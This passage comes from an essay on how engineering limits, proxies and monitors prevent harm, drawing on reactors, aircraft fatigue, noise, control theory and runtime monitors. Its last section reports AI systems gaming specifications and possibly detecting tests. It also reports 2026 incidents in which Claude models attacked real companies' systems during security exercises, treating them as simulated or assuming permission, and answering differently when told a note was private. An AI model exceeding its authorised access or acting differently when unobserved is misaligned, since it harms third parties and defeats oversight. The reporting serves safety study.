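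Later experiments supported the limits for the material Hobson had tested. Fuel rods from a test reactor broke when people handled them, although only 12 percent of the wall had reacted in one case and 6 percent in another. Both had been well above 2200°F. Hache and Chung found no such breakage among rods that had stayed within both limits, and concluded that each limit depends on the other.

But Hobson tested new tubes, and the NRC later acknowledged that the limits came from tests on cladding that had never been in a reactor. Cladding corrodes in the water and absorbs hydrogen over years of use, and a tube that bursts in an accident can absorb a lot more near the opening. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and in Japan found in the early 1980s that cladding with more than about 700 parts per million of hydrogen could be brittle even when less than 17 percent of the wall had reacted.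 Hache and Chung concluded that the participants in the 1973 hearing apparently didn't know about this effect. Meanwhile, reactor owners were leaving fuel in the core for longer, which gave the cladding more time to absorb hydrogen.

A research program that the NRC began on the problem in 1997 found other ways the cladding can become brittle, including through oxygen that enters the metal from the fuel side. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, says that the current limits "may not always ensure" that the cladding stays ductile. The agency still regards 2200°F as an upper limit for zirconium alloys but says that some cladding may need a lower one.

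The rule has changed much more slowly than the science. The NRC proposed new criteria in 2014, and its staff sent the commissioners a final draft in 2016. The commissioners told the staff to reconsider it in 2024. The 2026 proposal keeps the 2200°F limit in the existing rule and adds a voluntary alternative. Owners who chose the alternative would have to address the newer findings, but their limit would be in guidance rather than in the rule. The agency says it would check the safety of plants that stay under the existing rule every year. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the final version for November 23. It was evidently still pending on October 28, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the same presidential order.

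Another problem was unrelated to brittleness. The regulators of 1973 expected some tubes to swell and burst in an accident, but they assumed the fuel pellets would stay inside. In 2006, researchers in Norway heated a piece of fuel rod that had produced far more energy than US limits allow. More than 40 percent of the fuel had turned nearly to powder, and a large amount escaped through the burst. The regulators had not considered this when they chose the temperature limit and the 17 percent figure.

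*Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution Toward Fuel Fragmentation* (Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues, 2026) describes the two limits as surrogates, or proxies in the terms used here, for what regulators wanted, a core that water can still cool. (ECCS stands for emergency core cooling system.) The rule also explicitly requires a coolable core, and Armstrong and colleagues think regulators included this partly to guard against kinds of failure they had not foreseen. They also have doubts about the newer evidence, because many tests on heavily used fuel heated it by 5°C a second. Researchers inherited that rate from earlier experiments, and it doesn't represent how temperatures change in a real accident.

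The evidence for the 2200°F threshold is strong for fresh cladding and has held up for half a century. But the threshold applies to one material in one condition, and the material in the reactors gradually changed.

### Counting flights

Fuel cladding in a reactor ages through corrosion. Aircraft age partly through fatigue, in which a crack grows a little each time a part is loaded and unloaded, although no single load comes close to breaking it. Fatigue is a delayed physical harm, so an aircraft can stay within every limit on every flight and still break on a flight like any other.

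The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Its cabin held air at up to 8.25 psi above the pressure outside, and de Havilland had shown that the structure could hold twice that. On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up near the island of Elba after 1,290 pressurized flights, killing all 35 people aboard. On April 8, another broke up near Naples after about 900, killing 21.

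Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, England, put a third Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurized and depressurized the cabin. Water barely compresses, so a burst would release very little energy and the pieces would stay in place. The aircraft had already made 1,221 pressurized flights, and after 1,836 more cycles in the tank, the cabin split at the corner of a window. The stress there was about 70 percent of what the metal could bear in a single pull, much higher than de Havilland had estimated.

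In 1953, De Havilland had tested a section of cabin for fatigue. The section went through about 18,000 pressure cycles, 20 times as many as the Naples aircraft survived, before a crack opened at a window corner. But engineers had earlier used the same section to test the cabin's strength, at up to twice the normal pressure. That overload permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, where the stress was highest. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched parts. Each normal cycle then had to overcome this squeeze before it could pull a crack open, so cracks grew much more slowly. The aircraft that carried passengers had not been overloaded in this way, so they were less resistant to fatigue than the test section.

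Once engineers took fatigue seriously, they needed a quantity to watch. Cabin pressure was no use, because it was the same on the last flight as on the first. They could, however, count cycles and compare the count with the number that similar parts survive in tests. Most parts experience a mixture of large and small loads, and for these engineers use Miner's rule, which M. A. Miner published in 1945 and Arvid Palmgren had proposed for ball bearings in the 1920s. If a part would last N₁ cycles at one load and N₂ at another, and it has been through n₁ and n₂ of them, the fraction of its life it has used is

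D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

and the rule predicts failure when D reaches 1. Take a wing fitting with the following history:

| Load | Cycles to failure in tests | Cycles per year | Life used per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 10,000 | 200 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 100,000 | 3,000 | 0.03 |
| Light | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The fitting uses up 0.06 of its life each year, so the rule predicts failure after about 17 years. Fatigue lives vary much more than breaking strengths, and one part may last several times as long as an identical one. An engineer might therefore divide the predicted life by four and replace the fitting after four years.

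The running total D serves the same purpose for a slow hazard as a pressure reading does for a fast one. It rises well before anything breaks, engineers can calculate it for a particular aircraft, and it has a value at which the aircraft must come out of service. D condenses years of history into one number, but it loses some of that history because Miner's rule assumes that the order of the loads doesn't matter. The order mattered a great deal for the Comet test section, where early overloads extended the section's life but Miner's rule would have counted them as damage. In experiments, parts have failed with D well below 1 and well above it.

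Engineers therefore no longer rely on the number of flights alone. Since 1978, US rules have generally required designers of new airliners to assume that cracks will appear and to show that inspectors can find them before they grow to a dangerous length. This adds a second measured variable, crack length, which is more directly related to failure than the number of flights.

Fatigue could also be tested quickly, which may not be true of other delayed harms. It depends mostly on the number of pressure cycles and much less on the time between them, so investigators could put a cabin through a flight's worth of pressure in minutes and the equivalent of years of service in weeks. Corrosion is harder to speed up, and researchers have no obvious way to speed up the slow effects of AI on its users.

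### Noise, where damage has no starting point

A tank, a wing and a crack each have a point at which they break, but most hearing loss from workplace noise builds up over years, and there is no everyday noise level at which it suddenly begins. A single blast above roughly 130 to 140 decibels, however, can damage an ear at once.

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) recommends a limit anyway. NIOSH's *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998) sets it at an average of 85 decibels over an eight-hour shift, measured on a scale called dBA that is weighted toward the pitches people hear best. The institute compared noise-exposed workers with people of the same age who had not worked in noise. It estimated the excess risk, meaning the additional share who would have a material hearing impairment after a 40-year working life:

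| Average daily exposure | Excess risk after 40 years |
|---|---|
| 80 dBA | 1% |
| 85 dBA | 8% |
| 90 dBA | 25% |

The estimates are less certain below 85 dBA, because researchers had data on fewer workers there. The table shows no boundary at 85 dBA, and about one worker in twelve still loses a significant amount of hearing because of the job at that level. The legally binding US limit, set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, is 90 dBA, at which NIOSH estimates the figure is one in four. The two agencies accept different amounts of hearing loss from the same hazard, and NIOSH could have accepted less by choosing 80 dBA.

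Noise at work varies during the day, so NIOSH converts it into a daily dose:

D = 100 × (C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + …),

where C is the time a worker spends at each level and T is the time allowed at that level. The allowed time is eight hours at 85 dBA and halves with every 3 decibels, since 3 decibels is a doubling of sound energy. It is therefore four hours at 88 and one hour at 94. Someone who spends four hours at 85 and half an hour at 94 has a dose of 100 × (4/8 + 0.5/1), or 100, which is the daily maximum.

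The noise dose is the same sum as Miner's rule, with hours in place of load cycles. Engineers expect a part to break when Miner's sum reaches 1, but nothing in particular happens to a worker on the day the noise dose reaches 100. A dose of 100 marks the amount of risk NIOSH was willing to accept when it recommended the limit.

The third of the four conditions, a known threshold, is therefore too strict. A limit can work without a failure threshold if damage rises steadily with a measurable dose and someone decides how much risk to accept. This is why advocates of simple limits on AI sometimes cite noise rules as a precedent.

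Engineers accept some risk for tanks as well, but the level they accept has little effect on the pressure limit. If the five burst tests gave the true average and spread, 1 percent of tanks would burst below about 578 psi and 8 percent below about 598, so accepting the higher risk raises the limit by 20 psi, or roughly 3 percent. For noise, the same move from 1 percent to 8 percent raises the limit from 80 dBA to 85, which more than triples the permitted sound energy. People who disagree about acceptable risk will therefore set nearly the same limit when failure is abrupt, but not when harm is gradual. Employers, workers and regulators have argued over noise limits for decades.

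The method also works only after people have been harmed. NIOSH could estimate the 8 percent only because researchers had tested the hearing of people who had worked for years at different noise levels. The resulting limit protects later workers but came too late for the people who were tested.

### Ecosystems

Ecologists have looked for thresholds in ecosystems. Many environmental policies assume that an ecosystem can withstand pollution, warming or overfishing up to some level and will change abruptly beyond it. If so, governments could set limits just below that level, much as engineers do for a tank.

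Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues tested the assumption that ecological thresholds are common in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*, published in 2020. They assembled 36 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones), covering more than 4,600 measured effects of environmental change on natural communities. If thresholds were common, the effects should have stayed small under weak pressure and then jumped. The team rarely detected such a jump, either within a single meta-analysis or across all of them. Stronger pressure generally produced larger and more variable effects, without a clear break.

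Hillebrand and colleagues then simulated data that contained a threshold and added random variation. Even modest variation kept the statistical tests from detecting the threshold. Ecosystems may therefore have thresholds that researchers usually can't find in the kind of data available, which is nearly as bad for someone trying to set a limit as having no threshold. They concluded that "safe operating spaces" for ecosystems are unlikely to be quantifiable.

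One objection is that pooling data from many ecosystems can hide thresholds that are sharp in each of them. For example, each of 100 shallow lakes might turn from clear to murky at a different level of phosphorus, one at 21 micrograms per liter, the next at 22, and so on up to 120. The share of murky lakes would then rise in a straight line with phosphorus, even though every lake had changed abruptly. Some real lakes do change abruptly, and they may stay murky after the phosphorus falls back to its earlier level because the plants that kept the water clear have gone.

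The objection is valid, and it limits how far the lesson from noise extends. A smooth curve for a population is enough to set a limit if there are many separate cases and people can tolerate losing some of them. A government responsible for 100 lakes could decide to accept ten murky ones and cap phosphorus at 30 micrograms. The same curve is much less useful to a town that depends on one lake. That lake may turn murky at 21 micrograms or at 120. The curve for the other 99 doesn't show which, and the town can't test this without risking its only lake.

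## Whether a danger can be seen, and seen in time

Even if a town knew how much phosphorus its lake could tolerate, it would still have to measure the phosphorus early enough to act. Many dangerous quantities are harder to measure, and some cannot be measured directly, so engineers calculate them from quantities they can measure. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, gives an exact test of when this is possible.

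### Position and velocity

The test goes back to the engineer Rudolf Kalman's 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems*. Kalman called a system observable if people can work out the values of all its state variables from a finite record of its outputs, the quantities they can measure directly.

Suppose a trolley rolls along a straight track without friction. Its state consists of two numbers, position and velocity. If an instrument measures only position, and reads 10 meters and then 12 meters one second later, the trolley must be moving at 2 meters per second, so the record gives both numbers. Now suppose the instrument measures only velocity, and reads 2 meters per second for an hour. A trolley that started at 10 meters and one that started at 500 would produce identical records. Adding up the readings over time shows how far the trolley has moved, but not where it started.

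Larger systems need a general method. Write the state as a column of numbers x, and suppose that it changes at the rate Ax and that the instrument reads Cx, where A and C are matrices. For the trolley,

A = [0 1; 0 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The first row means that position changes at a rate equal to the velocity, and the second that velocity doesn't change. The instrument's reading is Cx, the reading's rate of change is CAx, the rate of change of that is CA²x, and so on. Each gives another equation for the unknown state. With n state variables, the first n of these contain all the information there is. Taha (2017), in *Observability and State Estimator Design of Dynamical LTI Systems*, writes the test by stacking C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ into one matrix. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent of one another.

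Yadav (2016), in *Output feedback control, Observability and Observer design*, works through the same system with three different instruments:

| Instrument reads | C | CA | Rank | Observable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | [1 0] | [0 1] | 2 | Yes |
| Velocity | [0 1] | [0 0] | 1 | No |
| Position plus velocity | [1 1] | [0 1] | 2 | Yes |

The velocity instrument fails because its second row is all zeros. Velocity never changes here, so watching it for longer adds no information.

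Yadav explains that a variable can't be observed when nobody measures it and it doesn't affect anything that people do measure. At Loy-Lange, for example, the thinning steel didn't change the steam pressure until the vessel tore open. Gilbert (1963) similarly wrote that an unobservable system can behave in ways that don't appear in its available outputs.

Engineers don't always need to know the whole state. Yadav also defines a weaker condition, detectability, which requires only that the outputs reveal the unstable parts of the state. A hidden disturbance that fades by itself may do no harm, but corrosion does not fade.

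The rank test gives a yes-or-no result and assumes that the equations are right and the instruments perfect. If each position reading could be wrong by half a meter, two readings one second apart would give the trolley's velocity only to within 1 meter per second, while readings ten seconds apart would give it to within 0.1. A better estimate therefore takes longer. In one of Yadav's simulations, a program that began with the wrong position and velocity needed about two seconds to correct them, and a hazard might develop faster than that.

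### A margin that no instrument reads

Nuclear engineers rely on this kind of inference. A pressurized water reactor keeps its cooling water at a pressure high enough that most of it stays liquid. Small bubbles still form on the hot fuel rods and carry heat away effectively. But if a rod gives off too much heat for the conditions around it, the bubbles merge into a film of steam. Steam conducts heat poorly, so the temperature of the rod's cladding jumps. Engineers call this a boiling crisis, or departure from nucleate boiling.

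Reactor engineers express the margin as a ratio, the heat flow that would cause a boiling crisis divided by the actual heat flow. *Design Bases for the Thermal Overpower ΔT and Thermal Overtemperature ΔT Trip* (Ellenberger, Chen and colleagues, 1986) describes how Westinghouse reactors keep this ratio above 1.3. No gauge could measure the ratio directly, because a core has tens of thousands of rods and the heat flow that would cause a crisis has not occurred.

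The protection system starts from ΔT, the difference in temperature between the water leaving the reactor vessel and the water entering it. For a steady flow of liquid water, ΔT is roughly proportional to the reactor's power. A circuit shuts the reactor down if ΔT exceeds a setpoint, which it keeps recalculating. In simplified form, as a fraction of the normal ΔT at full power, the setpoint is

K₁ − K₂(T − T₀) + K₃(P − P₀) − f,

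where T is the average water temperature, P is the pressure, T₀ and P₀ are their normal values, and f is a penalty that applies when the top and bottom halves of the core produce very unequal power. Hotter water, lower pressure and lopsided power all bring a boiling crisis closer, so each lowers the setpoint.

Suppose K₁ is 1.30, K₂ is 0.015 per °F and K₃ is 0.0008 per psi, which are realistic values. In normal conditions the reactor shuts down at 130 percent of its usual ΔT. If the water is 10°F too hot, the pressure 100 psi too low and the penalty 0.10, the setpoint becomes

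1.30 − 0.15 − 0.08 − 0.10 = 0.97,

and the reactor shuts down at 97 percent. Flow matters too, because half the flow at the same power would double ΔT. The designers assume the lowest flow the license allows, and a separate trip shuts the reactor down if the flow drops too far.

The method fails if the water leaving the core starts to boil, because extra heat then turns the water into steam without making it hotter, and ΔT stops rising even though the power is still going up. The designers therefore added a limit that keeps this water below its boiling point, largely so that ΔT remains a valid measure of power.

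Each reading in the formula also has an error. Westinghouse originally added the allowances for these errors together, as if every instrument could be wrong in the worst direction at once, and later combined them statistically. Four independent errors of 2 percent add up to 8 percent by the older method, but only 4 percent by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. *Reactor Core Safety Limits (SLs)*, a licensing document for the AP1000 reactor, also states its goal statistically, requiring a 95 percent probability, at 95 percent confidence, that the hottest rod avoids a boiling crisis.

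Inference also creates new ways to fail, because someone can get the arithmetic wrong. The NRC's *Nonconservative Errors in Overtemperature Delta-Temperature (OTdT) Setpoint Caused by Improper Gain Settings* (1991) warned reactor owners about incorrect voltage settings in this circuit. With those settings wrong, the reactor might shut down too late even if every sensor were accurate.

### Three Mile Island

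On March 28, 1979, the operators of a pressurized water reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, misjudged how much water surrounded the fuel, and about half the core melted. The accident began when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened as it should, and the reactor shut down. The valve then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. Water escaped through the valve for more than two hours.

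The operators had no instrument that measured the water level in the core. They relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tall tank that opens into the cooling loop and normally holds water with steam above it. In ordinary operation the rest of the system is full of liquid, so a falling level in the pressurizer means that the system is losing water.

As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the loop began to boil, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer. Suppose the pressurizer can hold 40 cubic meters and starts half full, while the rest of the loop is full and holds 300, for a total of 320 cubic meters of water. If the system then loses 60 cubic meters and steam fills 70 cubic meters of the loop, 230 cubic meters of water remain in the loop and 30 in the pressurizer. The pressurizer's level has risen from 50 to 75 percent, although the system has lost nearly a fifth of its water.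 At the real plant, the operators' training had stressed the danger of letting the pressurizer fill completely. When they saw the level rise, they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water.

Other instruments in the control room showed the information the operators needed. At 580°F, water boils if the pressure falls below about 1,330 psi, so readings of 580°F and 1,200 psi meant that the loop contained steam. In Kalman's terms, the operators could infer a part of the state from temperature and pressure together that they couldn't infer from the pressurizer level. US regulators later required reactors to have instruments that show how close the water is to boiling.

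### What a proxy needs

ΔT and the pressurizer level are both proxies, quantities that people measure in place of the one that matters. A little algebra shows what a proxy needs if a limit on it is to prevent harm. Let h be the dangerous quantity, p the proxy, and z everything else that affects the proxy, and take the simplest case,

p = h + z.

Engineers want to keep h below a threshold H. Since h = p − z, they can do this by limiting p if they know how low z can go. If z never falls below −10, keeping p below H − 10 is enough. If z has no lower bound, h can be arbitrarily large while p looks normal, so no limit on p can guarantee that h stays below H.

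So a law has to connect the proxy to the hazard, or nobody could write the equation down. The law must also hold in the conditions of an accident. At Three Mile Island, z was the volume of steam in the loop, which was close to zero for years and became large during the accident. Finally, nothing should be able to move the proxy by more than the margin allows while leaving the hazard unchanged. If something can, engineers may be able to measure it and correct for it, as the ΔT circuit does with pressure.

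Anything that raises p but not h causes a false alarm, which costs money and tempts people to ignore the next alarm, whereas anything that lowers p but not h hides the danger.

Unlike gas in a tank, people sometimes have a reason to fool a gauge. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The test equipment was accurate, but laboratory emissions were a reasonable proxy for road emissions only until a company had a reason to make the two differ and did so.

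This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, while writing about British monetary policy, that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The relationship between p and h usually comes from records made when nobody had much reason to change z. Once p carries a reward or a penalty, people look for the cheapest way to change it. Fixing the cause of a pressure excursion might cost a plant $50,000, while leaving the excursion out of the log costs nothing. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of recorded excursions can therefore earn it without making the plant safer.

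The same problem affects proxies for AI, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. The system under test could also cause it. Dalrymple and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems exploited gaps between their designers' specifications and intentions. They also warn that an AI system might recognize features found only in a test environment and behave differently there. Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to detect the test, but a capable AI system might work out on its own that it was being tested.

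### How early a limit has to act

A sound measurement can still arrive too late. Consider a chemical reactor whose contents heat themselves at 0.5°C a minute when they are at 100°C, and suppose this rate doubles with every further 10°C. At 150°C, a violent second reaction begins. The time it takes to get there from a limit L is

t = (10 / ln 2) × (1/r_L − 1/r_F),

where r_L and r_F are the heating rates at the limit and at 150°C, which gives:

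| Limit | Heating rate at the limit | Time until 150°C |
|---|---|---|
| 100°C | 0.5°C per minute | 28 minutes |
| 110°C | 1°C per minute | 13.5 minutes |
| 120°C | 2°C per minute | 6.3 minutes |
| 130°C | 4°C per minute | 2.7 minutes |
| 140°C | 8°C per minute | 54 seconds |

Suppose a thermometer inside a metal sleeve takes 30 seconds to register a change, the controls and a valve take another 10, and cold water needs 200 seconds to fill the jacket around the reactor and take effect. The total delay is four minutes, so a limit of 130°C is clearly too high. A limit of 120°C appears to leave two minutes to spare, but it may also be too high.

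The reason is that cooling has a maximum strength. Suppose it can lower the temperature by at most 3°C a minute. Four minutes after passing 120°C, the batch is at about 132°C and heating itself at 4.5°C a minute, so its temperature keeps rising even with the cooling fully on. The point of no return is 126°C, where the heating rate reaches 3°C a minute. For the cooling to take effect before then, the limit can't be higher than about 117°C, which is 33 degrees below where the violent reaction starts. Doubling the strength of the cooling would raise the highest workable limit only to about 122°C, and halving the delay would raise it to about 121°C.

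If the process speeds up, F in the earlier inequality, (F − L) / r > d, has to be the last point from which the available equipment can still bring the process back, which may be well short of the point where anything breaks.

Designers can recover some of the lost time by acting on a forecast. Water takes time to travel from the core to the temperature sensors, and the sensors take time to respond. The circuit that Ellenberger and colleagues describe compensates for both delays by accounting for how fast the average temperature is changing. With realistic settings of 25 and 3 seconds, if the temperature rises steadily by 0.2°F a second, the circuit responds as if the water were 4.4°F hotter than the sensor reads (22 seconds × 0.2°F per second). The 25-second setting produces the forecast, and the 3-second setting smooths out noise, which would otherwise look like rapid change.

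Operators are given more time to respond than automatic circuits are. Under the AP1000 document, if coolant pressure exceeds its safety limit while the reactor is running, operators have an hour to correct the pressure and shut the reactor down. If the reactor is already shut down, they have only five minutes to lower the pressure, because a cooler vessel may be less ductile. Neither deadline is an estimate of how long the vessel would last. The document warns that exceeding the limit may cause immediate failure, so the main protection has to come from safety valves and automatic shutdown.

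### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists have a general theory of what an interlock can do, in which the machine is a program and the interlock is a monitor that halts it. A run of the program is a sequence of states, possibly infinite. A property is the set of runs that satisfy some requirement.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, divide requirements into two basic types. A safety property stipulates that some bad thing never happens. If a run violates it, there is an identifiable point by which the violation has occurred, and nothing that happens afterward can repair it. "The pressure never exceeds 150 psi" is a safety property. A liveness property stipulates that some good thing eventually happens, as in "every request gets an answer". However long a request has been waiting, an answer could still come, so no finite record can prove a violation. In symbols,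 for a property P:

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning α such that no continuation β puts αβ in P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β that puts αβ in P.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the pump runs until the tank is full" means that the pump doesn't stop before the tank is full (safety) and that the tank eventually fills (liveness).

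The formal sense of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one. A hospital ventilator that never delivers any air satisfies the safety property of never delivering too much, but it kills the patient. Dalrymple and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the most important requirements on a system's behavior.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is follow a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. The monitor has access to only one run, so it can't apply a rule that depends on other runs. It can't take future steps into account, so it must stop a run that has gone wrong even if later steps might have put it right. It must also decide after a finite number of steps, so it can't wait forever to find out whether an answer arrives.

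One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this rule with one bit of memory, which records whether the program has read a file. If the program has read one and tries to send a message, the monitor halts it.

A monitor that works by halting the program cannot enforce every safety property. A rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a shared printer is a safety property, because a violation can be identified once the ten seconds have passed. But the monitor can't prevent that violation by halting the program, because the clock keeps running. If the rule allows a thousand program steps instead of ten seconds, the monitor can enforce it, since a halted program takes no more steps, but the person waiting for the printer is no better off.

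*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, builds this difference into the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The distinction matters a great deal in a chemical plant, where a computer can keep a valve closed but can only observe a reaction that is already under way. In Leveson's example of the catalyst and the cooling water, the software responded to a fault by leaving every control as it was, which is roughly what halting a program does, and the reactor overheated.

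### Harm that no single run contains

Some requirements apply to a whole collection of runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a limit on a system's average response time over all its runs. Suppose the limit is one second and each request is a separate run. If nine requests take half a second and one takes ten seconds, the average is 1.45 seconds and the system fails. If 99 requests take half a second and one takes ten seconds, the average is about 0.6 seconds and the system passes. The ten-second run is identical in both cases, so a monitor with access only to that run could not determine whether the system meets the limit.

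Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty. A property is a set of acceptable runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs.

The loan refusals mentioned earlier have the same structure. Suppose a lender's software approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 450 of 1,000 from another. A monitor that checks one application at a time can't detect the difference. The obvious fix is to treat all 2,000 decisions as one long run and keep a tally. The rule "Stop if the approval rates differ by more than 10 percentage points after the first 200 applicants from each group" is an ordinary safety property of that run. So whether a harm escapes a monitor depends partly on how much of the record the monitor can use. The tally works for a single lender with complete records, but not if the pattern appears only across twenty lenders who don't share their records.

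Other hyperproperties can't be turned into a tally, because they depend on runs that never took place. Noninterference, a standard requirement in computer security, means that the commands of people with access to secrets must have no effect on what other people observe. Checking a run requires comparing it with the run that would have occurred without those commands, which no log contains. A tester can sometimes produce the missing run by running a second copy of the program with the commands removed. Clarkson and Schneider show that when a fixed number of runs is enough to expose any violation, the methods for proving safety properties still apply. But nobody can rerun the weeks a person spent talking to a persuasive chatbot to see what would have happened without it.

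Delay causes a different problem. Suppose a factory pumps a solvent into the ground, where it drifts 100 meters a year toward a well one kilometer away. "No solvent ever reaches the well" is a safety property, since the solvent's arrival is an identifiable event that nobody can undo. But a monitor on the pump can block only what the pump does, and the solvent reaches the well ten years after it was pumped. If the factory stops pumping on the day the solvent appears in the well, ten years' worth of solvent is still on its way. To prevent the harm, the monitor would have had to stop the pump on the first day, when its records held nothing unusual.

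### Enforcing a stricter rule

Schneider also points out that a monitor that can't enforce a requirement P may still be able to enforce a stricter requirement P′ that implies it. The factory's monitor could keep solvent out of the well by blocking every discharge of solvent, without having to predict anything about groundwater. Similarly, a rule against sending messages after reading a file prevents the program from sending out secrets it has read in files, even though the monitor can't recognize a secret.

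A stricter rule can sometimes secure an outcome that looks like liveness. Schneider points out that no monitor can guarantee that a paying customer will receive the service, because the seller can always stop after taking the money. But a monitor could forbid payment until the seller has provided the service. Every customer who pays has then already received it, though the seller risks not being paid.

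A stricter rule also blocks harmless behavior. If a program sends 10,000 messages after reading files and ten of them leak secrets, a rule against sending messages after reading files blocks 999 harmless messages for every leak. At the extreme, a rule that never lets the program run guarantees every safety property, but it also blocks everything useful the program does. A stricter rule is therefore most useful where the harm is severe and the harmless behavior it forbids is rare or of little value.

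Tightening a rule so that it forbids more runs can never make a system violate a safety property, but it can make the system violate a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no fixed rule for choosing among them. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the program meets the requirement that its possible outputs not depend on the secret. Removing the first two options makes it always output the secret, which violates the requirement. A rule that stopped the program from reading the secret would have worked, because any program that never reads the secret meets the requirement.

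Someone therefore has to show that the stricter rule implies the one that matters, which depends on facts about the system. The rule about files and messages works only if the monitor recognizes every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may lie deep inside the system. Suppose one program copies a file into a shared folder, and a second program uploads whatever it finds there. If the monitor doesn't count the copying as sending a message or the uploading as reading a file, the contents leave the computer without either program breaking the rule. A strict rule can spare engineers from having to recognize a secret, but they still have to find every way that data can leave the computer.

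## Harms that depend on meaning and context

A rule against all messages prevents secrets from leaking, but it also blocks every useful message. A safeguard that blocks only an AI system's harmful outputs has to distinguish them from harmless ones, and when the harm depends on meaning, the two can be physically identical.

Suppose two people ask a chatbot how much paracetamol they can take for a bad back, and both are told "two 500-milligram tablets, up to four times a day", the usual maximum for a healthy adult. But one of them is already taking the same daily amount of paracetamol in a cold remedy. If she follows the advice, she will take 8 grams a day, which is twice the maximum and enough to injure her liver. The two answers are identical, so a monitor that checks only the answers has to allow both or block both.

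Her cold remedy is an ordinary physical fact, and a monitor with that information could distinguish the two cases. At Loy-Lange, the pressure reading didn't show the thickness of the steel. With medical advice, the missing variable changes from one question to the next. It might be another medicine, a pregnancy or a child who will take the tablets.

### A chatbot that must never give harmful advice

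Dalrymple and colleagues name two difficulties in writing a formal rule against harmful advice. One is that whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the world that can combine in complicated ways, so a reliable rule would need a very detailed model of the world. For the paracetamol answer, the model would have to include what else the person takes, how well her liver works and whether she will follow the answer as written.

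The other difficulty is that "harm" is vague, and people dispute the edge cases. Suppose a chatbot encourages a man to leave a secure job he hates, and a year later he is poorer but happier. Even if we knew everything about his finances and mood, that would not settle whether the advice harmed him. Better measurement can help when facts are missing, but it can't resolve disputes about what counts as harm.

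An authority can sometimes settle the edge cases by choosing a definition. Before NIOSH could estimate the risk from noise, it had to choose how much hearing loss counts as an impairment. That was fairly easy because a hearing test gives a number, so NIOSH could set a cutoff. A general chatbot has no such number, but Dalrymple and colleagues think narrow definitions of this sort are often possible for AI systems with a single task. For automated medical research, for example, the rule could limit how dangerous the molecules identified by the system may be.

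A possible way around the missing facts is to require only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues object that checking this would require a reliable way to extract an AI system's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody can read its inner workings. A series of accidents in 2026 illustrated some of this difficulty.

### Real companies taken for a simulation

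*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into other organizations' computers. Each model was doing a security exercise that required it to find secret information on a fictional company's machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

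In such an exercise, the model is assigned to break into the target. Exactly the same command is an intrusion if it is sent to a real company. Claude Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, affected 15 outside systems and got into a real security company's database, while its output repeatedly described the setting as a simulation.

The model had evidence that could have shown whether the system was real or simulated. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time and asked whether each came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79 percent to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real about 1 percent of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original. But even without being asked, the original described the results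 as part of the simulation in 72 percent of cases.

Recognizing that the target might be real was not enough to stop the model either. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, with and without stronger signs that the internet was real. The added signs raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent either way. Telling the model outright that the target was live on the public internet did stop it from taking that route, although in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

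Claude Opus 4.7 got a different fact wrong. It recognized that its target was a real company, but it assumed that the exercise allowed the attack because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. Whether the attack was harmful depended on permission, which can't be determined from the commands alone. Companies often pay security firms to break into their systems, which is harmless because a contract permits it.

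Beliefs turned out to be a poor basis for a rule, because an inspector would need to know which of a model's answers to use. In July, Anthropic reported that the models attacked real targets because they apparently believed them to be simulated. In September, it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said. When researchers interrupted replays of the Mythos 5 incident to ask about real-world effects, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when they described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

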